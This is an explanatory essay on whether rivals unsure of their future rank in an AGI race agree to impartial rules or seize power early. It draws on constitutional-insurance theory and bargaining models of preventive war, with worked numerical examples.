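# Uncertainty about future rank: when rivals seize power early instead of agreeing to impartial rules

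## Three choices for rivals who do not know where they will rank

An actor's future rank is its position relative to its rivals once a contest for power is over. Rivals usually have to decide how to treat one another before they know what their ranks will be. Economists who study constitutions have argued that this ignorance can be useful, because people who cannot tell whether they will end up strong or weak have a selfish reason to agree now on rules that are fair to everyone. Scholars of international relations have found that the same situation can be dangerous, because an actor that fears ending up weak may go to war, race ahead or tighten its control at home while it still has the means. Both lines of thought bear on the competition over advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

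Suppose two states are each a few years away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Neither government knows who will lead in five years. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some people believe the first country to develop AGI could dominate the world. Both governments in this example have heard that idea. They can agree on rules that protect whichever of them loses, try to seize control now, or wait and compete.

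### Agreeing, seizing and waiting

In this kind of agreement, the rivals settle on impartial rules before anyone knows the ranks, and the rules protect whoever turns out to be weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example in which the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) sketches a similar deal in which the two powers agree on how to divide future resources and install automated systems to monitor and enforce the division.

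Such a deal is a form of political insurance. Each side accepts limits on its power now in return for protection if it later loses that power. Forethought compares this to insuring a house against lightning, which is possible only before the lightning strikes. But while a householder can sue an insurer that refuses to pay, no court can enforce a deal between the United States and China, and a winner strong enough to take everything would have good reason to break its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that an actor cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it becomes stronger. A rival that expects the winner to break the deal has little reason to sign it.

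Seizure means taking decisive control before the contest has decided who ranks where. A state can attack its rival, sabotage the rival's computing centres, or race so hard that the rival never catches up. At home, a government or a faction within it can consolidate power, for instance by filling the courts and the army with loyalists or taking command of the AI laboratories. The most ambitious seizures aim for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define this advantage as one the holder can also keep indefinitely. They think it far from clear that AI could give anyone such a lead. Foreign governments may still fear that a rival will gain one, and act on that fear.

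A rival that waits and competes keeps building and lets the competition decide the ranking. It avoids the concessions of a treaty and the risks of a war, and for a while both remain possible. But the leader will lose interest in sharing once it is sure of winning, and the laggard may lose the ability to strike. Waiting also leaves time for precautions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organisation RAND, propose that the United States reduce the danger of conflict by making its AI ecosystem more resilient.

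Racing and competing both involve building fast, but only racing counts as seizure. The difference is that a racer expects a lead to bring a first-mover advantage (a lasting gain from reaching a capability, or acting, before a rival) large enough to end the contest, while a competitor expects the contest to continue. A foreign intelligence service that photographs a new computing centre may be unable to tell whether a racer or a competitor built it.

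### Who the rivals are and what they could lose

For a state, the worst outcome of falling behind is losing its independence. Patell and Guest call this extreme case "trampling", in which a dominant state undermines another country's survival. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy lists lesser losses: shrinking bargaining leverage, escalating demands from the stronger side and the risk of a later war on worse terms. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises an argument that superpowers would treat a large disadvantage in AI as a national security emergency, and would disable a rival's project rather than wait for the rival to use it against them.

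A company that falls behind can lose its customers, its investors and its best staff, and with them any say in how the technology develops. It has no army, so it would normally seize power by racing, buying up competitors or cornering the supply of scarce chips. A company can also alarm a foreign state it has no quarrel with, because that state may see it as an arm of its home government. Patell and Guest note that a government may buy strategic capabilities from private developers or draw closer to them over time, and that adversaries may believe the two are closely linked even where few links exist.

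Inside a government, the rivals may be parties, security services, or a ruling circle and its opponents. The losers could forfeit office, perhaps their liberty, and, if the winners use AI to entrench themselves, any prospect of returning to power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the time for agreeing on limits is running out here, as it is between states. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain massive power from AI, those people will do more to keep it, and it will be too late for restrictions.

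How far rivals can rely on each other's promises depends on the setting. Companies can sign contracts that courts enforce, while states have no authority above them. Factions fall between the two, because they live under a constitution that the winner may be able to rewrite.

### Real and imagined ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance". They would know nothing of their own individual features, so they could not rig the rules in their own interest (Liberty Fund, 2013). This ignorance is pretended, since a rich person who takes part still knows who is rich and sets that knowledge aside for the sake of the argument.

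The economist James Buchanan's "veil of uncertainty" relies instead on ignorance that people really have. Econlib, an economics website, gives his standard example, accident law. People do not know whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly all of them could agree on liability rules without pretending to know less about themselves than they do. Rawls would have a king choose rules as if he did not know he was king, while Buchanan would let him keep that knowledge and would look for rules from which even a king could expect to gain.

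Rivals' real ignorance of their future rank can end, but they can always imagine not knowing it. A state that has pulled far ahead in AI has lost most of its selfish reason to share. It can still ask what it would choose if it did not know its own position, and the answer may give it a moral reason to share.

### Preventive and preemptive action

Preventive action is acting now because one expects to be weaker later. For example, a government might wreck its rival's computing centres because it fears that, in three years, the AI running there would leave it defenceless. This is preventive because no attack is on its way, and the rival may not be planning one. Preemptive action is acting now because one believes the other side is about to act, as when a government learns that its rival will launch a crippling cyberattack tomorrow and cuts the rival's networks tonight.

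Levy distinguishes preemption from prevention by what the actor wants. Preemptors do not want war but feel that they have no choice, while preventers want a war soon because they fear a worse one later. Who fires the first shot does not reliably show which motive is present, since a state with a preventive motive sometimes prefers to provoke its adversary into starting the war so that the adversary takes the blame. Levy also reserves the term "preventive war" for military force used against an adverse shift in military power. Preventive action in the broad sense also includes covert action, an arms build-up or a search for allies, when used for the same purpose.

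The preemptive and preventive motives call for different remedies. Proof that the rival has no attack under way removes the reason to preempt. It does much less about the preventive motive, because leaders can still fear what a peaceful rival may be able to do in ten years. Levy's earlier *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* traces this motive to leaders' perception that their state is declining relative to a rising adversary, and to their fear of what will follow.

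### Four meanings of "uncertain about future rank"

People use this phrase for at least four situations, and an argument that works in one of them may fail in another.

In an open contest, the rivals are roughly matched and both know it, so either may win. Political insurance requires this situation. In Forethought's main example, the United States and China have equal chances of a decisive strategic advantage and agree that they do. Their agreement matters because if each side were privately sure of winning, neither would see much need for protection, even if an outsider considered the race open. Rendall and colleagues think that rivals in AI could well misjudge each other in this way, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and the available measures of its capabilities are imprecise.

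A leader that expects a rival to catch up is fairly sure that its rank will fall, but unsure how far it will fall and what will happen to it then. A power transition is the period in which a rising actor catches up with or overtakes the leading one, though Levy adds that a smaller shift can be alarming enough if it carries the rival across an important threshold, such as the possession of nuclear weapons. Who counts as the leader depends on what one measures. A state with a powerful army and second-rate AI is a leader in decline if AGI will matter more than armies. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly distinguish between a war to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly on AGI and a war to preserve a monopoly that the attacker already holds.

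It is also possible that nobody knows whether a power shift is coming at all. AGI might take decades, spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lead, or do less for military strength than its enthusiasts expect. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary of the United States may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage or that the United States is on course to get one, and may expect any such advantage to be temporary. Unlike in an open contest, where everyone expects a winner but does not know who it will be, there may be nothing to win. This doubt weakens the case for a dangerous attack, which would require great sacrifices to prevent something that might never happen. It can weaken the case for a demanding treaty for a similar reason. Doing nothing is also a gamble, as Levy observes, because a state does not know whether its decline will continue or how far it will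 go.

Finally, rivals may not know each other's intentions, even if they know how they will rank. A state might be certain that it will be the weaker one in five years but have no idea whether its stronger neighbour will leave it in peace. Intentions can also change. New leaders take office, and Patell and Guest warn that an adversary may expect even well-meaning leaders to grow more aggressive as they approach dominance. Doubt about intentions gives rise to the security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to be safe make the other side less safe. When a state builds AI-assisted defences because it fears its rival, the rival cannot see the motive and so has reason to be afraid too. This can lead to fear of an imminent attack, and with it preemptive action, even if each side wants only its own safety.

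These situations can overlap. A government may believe the race is open this year, expect to fall behind if nothing changes, and distrust its rival throughout.

### The dispute

Both camps assume selfish rivals who fear ending up weak, but they disagree about how such rivals will respond to that fear. Buchanan and other constitutional economists expect them to agree to impartial rules that protect whoever ends up weak, so long as nobody knows who that will be. Scholars who use the bargaining model, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred, answer that a declining actor cannot rely on its rival's promises and may do better to strike while it is strong. Theorists of mutual fear add that even two rivals who both prefer peace can frighten each other into acting first. Some of the disagreement may come from the different situations the camps have in mind,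 since the argument for impartial rules best fits an open contest and the argument for striking early usually begins with a leader who expects a rival to catch up. That cannot explain all of it, because rivals with even odds still have to judge whether the winner would keep its word and whether an attempt to seize power would succeed.

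## The case that uncertainty favours impartial rules

### How self-interest comes to resemble impartiality

Buchanan first worked out the veil of uncertainty with a fellow economist, Gordon Tullock. Their *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962) starts with a group that must decide how many of its members have to agree before it can act. Each member weighs the harm that other people's decisions may do to them against the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision. The potential harm shrinks as more people have to agree and disappears if everyone has a veto. The time and bargaining increase steeply near unanimity because every holdout can demand a larger share. A self-interested member wants the rule that minimises the sum of the two. If the group might confiscate property, that rule will come close to giving everyone a veto. On routine matters such as fire safety, the member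 will accept less protection in exchange for quicker decisions.

Buchanan and Tullock think that different members would also tend to want the same rule, because it will govern a long chain of decisions that nobody can foresee. Each member will be on the winning side of some decisions and the losing side of others. Members who do not know which side they will be on have no reason to tilt the rule towards either, so each looks for the rule that would best serve a person whose preferences fell more or less at random across the issues. They are like players who settle the rules of a game before they start to play. They may still disagree about how a rule would work in practice, but discussion can settle that kind of disagreement more easily than a conflict of interest.

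Buchanan and Tullock list six conditions that must all hold before a self-interested person would try to rig the rules. The person must be able to foresee which issues will come up, predict how some of them would turn out under the best general rule, and expect to dislike some of those outcomes. Another rule must exist that would produce better ones. The gain from that rule must outweigh the person's losses from it on all other issues, and everyone else must accept it. Buchanan and Tullock think the first four conditions may often hold. The fifth is much harder to meet, since even a dictator free to write the constitution would need to know almost everything about the future. The sixth fails because the others have no reason to accept a rule designed to benefit somebody else.

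Buchanan and the economist Geoffrey Brennan extended the argument in 1985 by asking what makes the veil thick or thin. One factor is how broad the rule is. A dairy farmer knows that a cut in milk subsidies would be costly, and will oppose it. The same farmer might support a rule ending political interference in all prices, because its overall effect on the farm is much harder to work out. Duration matters too, because people can often guess whom a rule will favour next year but not whom it will favour in thirty years. Over that time, as Liberty Fund describes Buchanan's view, each person will occupy "a vast and indeterminate range of roles". Negotiators can therefore create some of the uncertainty they need by making their rules broader and longer-lasting.

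Constitutions already contain devices of this kind. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) describes four: requirements that laws apply only to future conduct, apply to everyone, last a long time, or take effect after a delay. Suppose a legislature wants to make theft a capital crime. If the law covers past thefts, legislators can make sure that only outsiders suffer by checking that they and their friends have never stolen anything. If it covers future thefts, they cannot be so sure who will suffer. Some delegates to the American constitutional convention reasoned the same way about their own families. They urged one another to weigh the interests of all classes, and of large and small states, impartially, because their descendants would be spread among them.

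Brennan and Buchanan also explain why people would turn down a gamble that gives everyone the same chance. They imagine a lottery that picks one citizen to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Almost everyone would reject it, because the harm the winner could do them far outweighs what they could expect to gain. A race between two equal rivals for a decisive strategic advantage resembles this lottery, but each rival has an even chance of becoming the dictator, so whether they refuse to race depends on how the harm of losing compares with the gain from winning.

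### Why politicians create courts that can overrule them

Politicians know much more about their own prospects than Buchanan's constitution-makers do, yet they still create independent courts that can strike down their laws. Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, explained this by politicians' fear of losing elections. A majority that controls the judges can use them against the opposition, but the opposition may do the same if it later wins power. Politicians should therefore want independent courts if they expect elections to continue and expect to lose some of them.

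Japan shows what happens when the second condition is missing. The Liberal Democratic Party governed from 1955 to 1993 and had good reason to expect to keep winning. According to *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen 2001), American presidents pick fairly young Supreme Court justices because they can serve long after the president's party has lost power. Japanese prime ministers generally picked people in their early sixties, who had little time to change their views before mandatory retirement at seventy, and the party expected to still be in power to choose their replacements. Lower-court judges who ruled against the government on sensitive questions tended to get worse postings. The party's defeat in 1993 came as a surprise, which suggests that politicians' demand for protection depends on how secure they feel, and that overconfident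 politicians can demand too little.

Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, turned Ramseyer's idea into a general theory of constitutional insurance. Politicians first choose the institutions, and then an election, decided partly by luck, determines which of them will govern. Those who expect to lose want a court where they can challenge the winners, while those who are confident of winning want to govern without one. A court costs far less than a second legislative chamber because it needs only a few judges. It can also make a constitution possible, because parties that fear what the winner would do might refuse to sign without one.

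In 1975 the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner proposed an older theory, that politicians keep courts independent so that others will believe their promises. Ginsburg points out that this theory and the insurance theory lead to opposite predictions for countries where one party dominates. If courts exist to reassure the weak, they should be strongest in those countries, because small parties have most to fear there. Under the insurance theory they should be weakest, because the dominant party expects to keep governing and sees no need for protection. Ginsburg's own comparison of eighteen countries favoured the insurance theory. If that is right, impartial rules emerge only when the stronger side is afraid as well as the weaker.

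Ginsburg mainly discusses the founding of courts. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, asks why governments go on obeying them, and argues that parties which keep competing with each other can use a court to enforce mutual restraint. A government accepts an unwelcome ruling today because it will want its opponents to do the same when they are in office. In Stephenson's formal model, this works only if competition is close enough, the parties are forward-looking and dislike risk, and the judges are moderate. A party that cares only about this year will not give anything up for protection it may need in ten years. Even a patient party may stop obeying if rulings become so extreme that it loses more by obeying than it gains from the court's protection.

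Dixon and Ginsburg (2017), in *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*, distinguish three kinds of insurance for losing politicians. Insurance of power keeps the losers in politics, with the right to organise and to win office again. Insurance of policy makes it harder for the winners to undo everything the losers achieved. Insurance of the person protects former leaders from politically motivated prosecution.

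A winner may find some of these promises much easier to keep than others. In a contest between states, the victor might willingly spare the other side's leaders and let its people keep their own laws, but be reluctant to leave it strong enough to compete again. That last concession insures the loser's power, and without it the loser has to rely on the winner's goodwill to keep the other promises.

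### How much insurance a rival would want

Ginsburg's theory comes down to a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance of losing power, *L* the harm that a loser would suffer without protection, and *c* the cost of living under a court that one does not control. Politicians should want the court if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

The demand for insurance thus depends on the chance of losing power, the severity of the loss, and the premium, which is the constraint a government accepts now. Elections make the first of these visible, so the other two are easy to overlook. Suppose that two governments each have a 30 per cent chance of losing office. One expects a moderate successor that would reverse a few of its policies, a loss of 10 units. The other expects its successor to imprison its leaders, a loss of 100. Insurance is worth 3 to the first government and 30 to the second, so at a premium of 5 only the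 second will accept the constraints. By the same arithmetic, a state that sees only a one-in-ten chance of losing its independence could have good reason to accept strict limits on its AI programme.

The premium, meaning the limits a court places on whoever governs, is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. A government already in office faces these limits immediately, because the court can block its laws. A party drafting a constitution before an election will face them only if it wins. Ginsburg adds that the premium is lower if politicians expect the judges to be loyal to them. Whoever picks the judges therefore has a lower premium, but the insurance is worth less to the other side.

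Much of the premium consists of what the winner gives up by respecting the limits. Call this *G*, the extra gain from ruling without restraint. Each side has a chance of 1 − *p* of winning and so of forgoing *G*. If the limits protect the loser fully and cost nothing to run, a side that cares only about averages should accept them when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Two evenly matched rivals should both agree to limits on the winner if losing would hurt each of them more than unrestrained victory would benefit them. Even a favourite may have reason to agree. If defeat is three times as bad as unrestrained victory is good, any rival with more than a one in four chance of losing is better off with the limits. This calculation compares a contest with limits to one without them, and leaves out the option of ending the contest early by force.

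### What the argument takes for granted

Impartial rules work as insurance only if the loser survives to invoke them. A party that loses an election still has its members, voters and lawyers, and can take the new government to court. A conquered state may have no government left to complain, and a purged faction may have no leaders. The theory's defenders acknowledge this condition. Ramseyer requires that elections continue, Stephenson writes of ongoing competition, and Buchanan and Tullock want some movement between groups, so that today's losers can belong to a winning coalition later. All of them have in mind a political system in which losers usually get another chance, which they would not get in a race that ends with one side permanently in control.

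Someone also has to enforce the rules. Ginsburg admits that courts can be ineffectual, just as insurers can go bankrupt, and that a party may want to break the bargain once it has won. But constitutions are hard to amend and attacks on courts are politically damaging, so the winner may decide that breaking the bargain isn't worth it. Imperfect protection can also be worth having if the premium is low enough. The government that feared prison valued full protection at 30, so a court with only a one-in-five chance of restraining its successor would be worth 6, still more than the premium of 5. However, a court is most likely to fail when the winner is strongest, which is also when the loser needs it most. Writing a court into a constitution also doesn't prove that it can restrain anyone. Ginsburg and Versteeg report in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three-quarters of constitutions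 in force provide for constitutional review, including those of many non-democracies, although on Ginsburg's theory autocrats don't need it.

Vermeule helps to explain why constitution-makers have seldom relied on uncertainty alone. Rules that hide who will benefit from a decision also hide information that officials need to decide well. They can also make officials less active, because people who cannot see what they stand to gain have less reason to act. Vermeule thinks this is why the American constitution applies such rules mainly to Congress, which its framers feared would do too much, and less to the president, who they feared would do too little. Rival states would face a similar problem if they prolonged their uncertainty by choosing not to find out who was ahead, because each would give up information it needed for its own defence.

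James Madison, one of the main framers, doubted that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", would restrain people with a strong interest in ignoring them. He preferred to divide power among institutions whose ambitious officials would check one another. Vermeule regards this separation of powers as the constitution's main defence against self-interest and the veil rules as a supplement. He also notes that later officials, who know whom a rule favours, can exploit any ambiguity in its wording. Uncertainty may therefore help rivals agree on a rule, but once the uncertainty has gone they need some balance of power to uphold the rule, and their contest may have destroyed that balance.

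The argument also assumes that nobody can easily change the odds. Homeowners insure against lightning because they have little influence over where it strikes. A party that can jail its opponents or redraw the electoral map may find it easier to protect itself that way than to accept a strong court. In Ginsburg's model, chance helps decide the election, though the choice of institutions also affects each side's prospects. Buchanan and Tullock go further by assuming that a constitution needs unanimous consent, which rules out one group imposing its own. They concede that a dominant group aware of its power would never choose, for economic reasons, to share it equally, and that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting blocs, one of which is clearly ahead. This concession covers groups that are already dominant, but not the case that matters most for rivals in a race,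 where two groups are evenly matched and either could become dominant by moving quickly.

Insurance against losing can affect how hard rivals try to win. Ginsburg observes that a party may campaign less vigorously if it knows a court will protect it in defeat. Insurers call this moral hazard and regard it as a problem, but it could be an advantage in an arms race, because a state that would be protected if it came second has less reason to cut corners on safety to come first.

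Finally, the parties must either dislike risk or stand to waste something by fighting. Stephenson's argument requires that they dislike risk, but Ginsburg's does not. In Ginsburg's example, a risk-averse party chooses one certain year in government over a one-in-four chance of four years. Ginsburg argues that even a party indifferent to risk would value a court, since it will probably be out of power. This leaves out how much the winner gains. If power simply moves wealth from losers to the winner, each of four equal parties has a three-in-four chance of losing, but the winner collects from three losers, so the expected gains and losses cancel out. The same is true of two equal rivals. Parties indifferent to risk therefore need another reason to agree to limits, such as the money and lives that would be lost in an unrestrained struggle. Other parties may agree because they fear ruin more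 than they wish to dominate. A government that mainly wants to survive has such a reason, but one whose leaders would risk the country for a chance of supremacy may not.

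## The case that fear of decline leads to preventive war

In Buchanan's account, the people who write a constitution cannot predict whether they will end up better or worse off. Theorists of preventive war start with a state that is ahead today but has good reason to expect to lose its lead. Impartial rules would protect that state later only if its rival kept its word, so they are of little use to it, and it is still strong enough to attack instead.

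### Which side starts the war

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power-transition theory in 1958, against the common view that a balance of power keeps the peace. Organski described the world as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top that has arranged the international order to suit itself. While that state is far stronger than all the others, none of them can hope to overturn the order. The danger comes as a challenger that dislikes the order catches up with the dominant state. Dissatisfied states are usually those that grew strong after the older powers had divided the benefits among themselves. Organski expected the attacker to be one of these states, and to attack while it was still the weaker side.

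Organski and Jacek Kugler developed the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), which traces major wars to the difference in growth rates between the dominant nation and its challenger. In a later version, summarised by the University of Hawaii, wars are most likely, longest and largest when the two nations are roughly equal in power and the challenger is dissatisfied. That version also ranks the sources of growth by how suddenly they can change. Population changes slowly, while a government's ability to draw on its country's resources can change fast.

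Preventive-war theorists expect the leading state to be more dangerous than the rising one. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that such wars typically begin with a dominant military power that fears a deep decline. The risk is greatest when its army is still superior but its economy and population are falling behind, because more weapons will not reverse that kind of decline. Levy adds that the particular quarrel matters less in these wars than power does. He expects the motive to be stronger the faster a state expects to decline, the further behind it expects to fall, and the more likely it thinks a later war is.

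The two schools disagree about timing. A rising state would have better odds if it waited a few years past parity, so preventive-war theorists see little reason for it to attack sooner. Defenders of power-transition theory can reply that the rising state may find the existing order intolerable or doubt that its growth will last. But a state that doubts its growth will last is afraid of decline. Michael Beckley has similarly argued that rising powers become aggressive when they realise they will not catch up.

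Organski and Kugler allowed for an attack from either side. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, they write that one nation's gains may frighten others into trying "to reverse this gain by war", or that the gaining nation may use force to make its advantage permanent. The schools therefore differ mostly in emphasis, but an outsider who wants to prevent a war would try to satisfy the challenger on one view and reassure the leader on the other.

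### Why both sides would rather make a deal

None of this explains why two states would fight instead of negotiating, which is the central question of Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each state can expect $30 from war, so both would do better with a fifty-fifty split, or any other split that gives each more than $30.

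The same reasoning works for unequal states. If state A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *a* and *b* as fractions of the prize, then both prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width equals the total that the two sides would lose by fighting. If A is stronger, it can demand a larger share, but the range still exists.

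Fearon argued that an adverse shift in power is not enough to make war rational, a point he thought earlier writers on preventive war had missed. A riser doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has reason to offer enough concessions, now and later, to keep the leader content. And if war will be just as wasteful after the balance has shifted, it is unclear why the leader should expect the riser to attack then. For war to be rational, something must also prevent a deal, and Fearon found that the obstacle is a commitment problem.

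Some prizes may look impossible to share, such as sole control of a decisive technology. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that war over such a prize is another case in which the parties cannot bind themselves to an agreement. The two states could draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser would have no reason to respect the result.

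### A bargain that fails

Imagine that two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. Either can start a war, which costs each side 0.1 once, and the winner of a war today takes both prizes. The leader would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.2 tomorrow, and everyone knows this. If the leader attacks now, it can expect

0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.

To avoid a war, the riser can give up all of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the riser could fight for the second prize and expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most 0.3 for the leader. The leader therefore gets at most 1.3 from peace, so it attacks.

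Yet both sides would do better than war under a deal that gave the leader all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's. The leader would get 1.6 in total and the riser 0.4, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 from war. The riser would gladly sign this deal today, but tomorrow it would break it, because it could then get 0.7 by fighting instead of 0.4. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* stresses that both sides can foresee this. The riser would like to give a guarantee and the leader would like to accept one, but both know it would be worthless.

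The leader in this example doesn't expect the riser to attack it. If the two reach tomorrow without a war, they won't fight then, because they can still strike a bargain on the new terms. As Fearon points out, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept. It need not think its rival hostile or especially greedy. Each understands the other perfectly, and the riser breaks its promise because it can get more by doing so.

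The example assumed that the leader would bargain well tomorrow and get the most the riser would concede. In Fearon's own model, the riser dictates terms and leaves the leader only what it could get by fighting. That would be 0.1 here, so peace would be worth 1.1 and the case for attacking would be stronger.

A higher cost of war or a milder decline can restore peace. If war cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, the leader would be indifferent between war and the best peaceful deal, and at any higher cost it would prefer peace. If the cost stayed at 0.1 but the leader's chance of winning fell only from 0.8 to 0.5, it could expect up to 0.6 tomorrow, and a total of 1.6 is better than war.

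Patience makes politicians readier to obey a court, but it can make a declining leader readier to attack, because the leader fights to secure a future prize. With the original numbers, the leader would attack only if it valued tomorrow at more than 60 per cent of today. A far-sighted government may therefore be easier to cooperate with while the contest is open, but more dangerous once it knows it is losing ground.

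The riser can also keep the peace by limiting its growth. Suppose it limits itself so that its chance of winning tomorrow is 0.6. The leader can then expect up to 0.5 tomorrow and 1.5 in all, just enough to stop it from attacking. The riser keeps 0.5, which is better than the 0.3 it would get from a war today. Fearon notes that rising states can therefore want to give away or limit the sources of their new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain too, as a way of doing this. The limit works only if the riser cannot undo it in secret. A province is hard to take back without anyone noticing, but a government that promised to stop improving its AI models could secretly resume.

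### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell turned the argument into a general condition. Let *B* be the total value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and in future. Let *R* be what the riser could secure by fighting today, *R′* what it could secure by fighting in the next period, and *L* what the leader could secure by fighting today. If δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to this one, peace must fail when

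δ*R′* − *R* > *B* − (*R* + *L*).

The left side measures how much stronger the riser is about to become. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would lose by fighting. In the example above, the riser would get 0.3 by fighting today and 0.7 by fighting tomorrow, a rise of 0.4. The surplus is only 0.2, because the two sides have 2 to divide and war would leave them with 1.8.

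The speed of the shift matters because the riser can hand over only what it has. If the leader declines over twenty years, the riser has twenty years to compensate it, and the shift in any one year may be smaller than what a war would destroy. If the same decline happens in a single year, the riser has to compensate the leader out of that year's prize, which may not be enough. Countries have usually overtaken one another slowly, through economic growth. A state that expected its rival to reach AGI next year would face a much more abrupt change.

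Powell found the same mechanism in two other situations. One is a contest in which striking first is an advantage. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which worsens its own odds. The other is a dispute over something that confers power, such as a mountain pass. A concession weakens the state that makes it and invites further demands. Fearon later showed that rivals can get through a long series of such demands without a war if each one changes the odds only slightly. The danger comes from a sudden, fairly large shift. Powell calculated that if war destroys a fifth of the prize, a single concession makes war certain only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Advanced chips might work like the mountain pass, since a state that conceded them to its rival would help it catch up.

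The condition can also hold inside a country. Powell supposes that a ruling faction decides whether to fight a foreign state, that it must leave its domestic opponents a minimum share of the country's wealth, and that victory would help it stay in office. Say the country has an even chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the prize, and the opponents' minimum share is a fifth. The faction has an even chance of keeping power in peace, but a 90 per cent chance after a victory. To do as well from a settlement as from fighting, it would need its country to get about 67 per cent of the prize, but the foreign state will concede no more than 55 per cent. The country as a whole would gain from a deal at 50 per cent, but the faction goes to war because it cannot trust its opponents to look after it once they are in office.

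A state may also attack to avoid the cost of deterring its rival forever. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism. It requires no shift in power, only a sufficiently expensive arms race and a sufficiently cheap war. If a government had to spend a tenth of national income every year to deter a rival, a war that cost two years' income would pay for itself in twenty years, provided the government was sure to win and victory ended the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war.

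All these calculations assume that a war settles the dispute. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that commitment-problem theories are incomplete because they explain why fighting begins but not how it removes the problem so that peace can follow. In the two-period example, the winner takes everything. If an attack only delayed the riser, the leader would face the same choice between war and decline when the riser recovered.

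### When decline is only a possibility

So far the leader has known that it will fall behind. Suppose instead that the shift comes only with probability *w*, and that otherwise the leader's chance of winning stays at 0.8. If nothing changes, the weaker side could expect 0.1 from a war tomorrow, so the leader can get as much as 0.9 then. If the shift comes, it can get at most 0.3, as before. Peace is worth at most

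1 + 0.9 × (1 − *w*) + 0.3 × *w* = 1.9 − 0.6*w*.

War today is still worth 1.5, so the leader gains from it only if *w* is more than two thirds. A leader that sees an even chance of decline should keep the peace, provided that its rival will give up enough in return. (When *w* is small, the leader must leave its rival slightly more than this formula implies, or the rival would itself fight today, but the leader still does better in peace.) The threshold depends on how the two would bargain tomorrow. If the rival could always hold the leader to what it would get by fighting, the leader would gain from war today whenever *w* exceeded one third.

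*Peaceful Uncertainty* develops this idea in a fuller model. Earlier models assume that states know what power shifts are coming, but in this one states have to estimate those shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems can still cause war, but less often than the earlier models predict, because a leading state that isn't sure it is declining has more reason to wait. A sudden window of advantage for one side is also less of a threat to peace.

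Now suppose the two rivals are equal, which is the situation political insurance is meant for. Each would win a war today with probability 0.5. Tomorrow one will have a 0.8 chance of winning and the other 0.2, but nobody knows which will be which. War today is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9 to each. Peace could be worth as much as 1.6 to one of them if it received all of today's prize, but the other would then get less than it expects from war. If they instead split today's prize evenly and divide tomorrow's according to strength, each can expect 1, which is better than war for both.

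Expected decline gives a rival a motive to attack, but uncertainty alone does not if the rival is as likely to gain ground as to lose it. The equal rivals are in this position, and each expects, on average, to be as strong tomorrow as it is today. A war now would only replace one gamble with another and add losses from fighting. This holds even when the stakes are higher. If tomorrow's prize were worth 10 instead of 1, because AGI was expected to settle the ranking for a very long time, each rival could expect 5.4 from war and 5.5 from peace.

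Uncertainty kept these rivals at peace, but they may fight once they learn which of them will be stronger. Suppose one learns today that it will be the weaker, while the two are still evenly matched. War is still worth 5.4 to it, but peace is now worth at most 3.1, which is all of today's prize, worth 1, plus the 2.1 it could make its rival concede tomorrow. So it attacks, although neither side's present strength has changed. A treaty to share tomorrow's prize equally, signed while neither knew its future rank, would not prevent the attack unless somebody could enforce the treaty, because the rival, by then stronger, could get 7.9 by fighting and would not settle for 5.

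Equals can still go to war if they have different information, a possibility the example leaves out. If each of the states dividing $100 were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division could satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational states with the same information should agree on the odds, so such confidence must come from things that one side knows and the other doesn't. The states can't easily settle their disagreement by talking, because each gains from exaggerating its strength and might spoil its plan for winning by revealing it.

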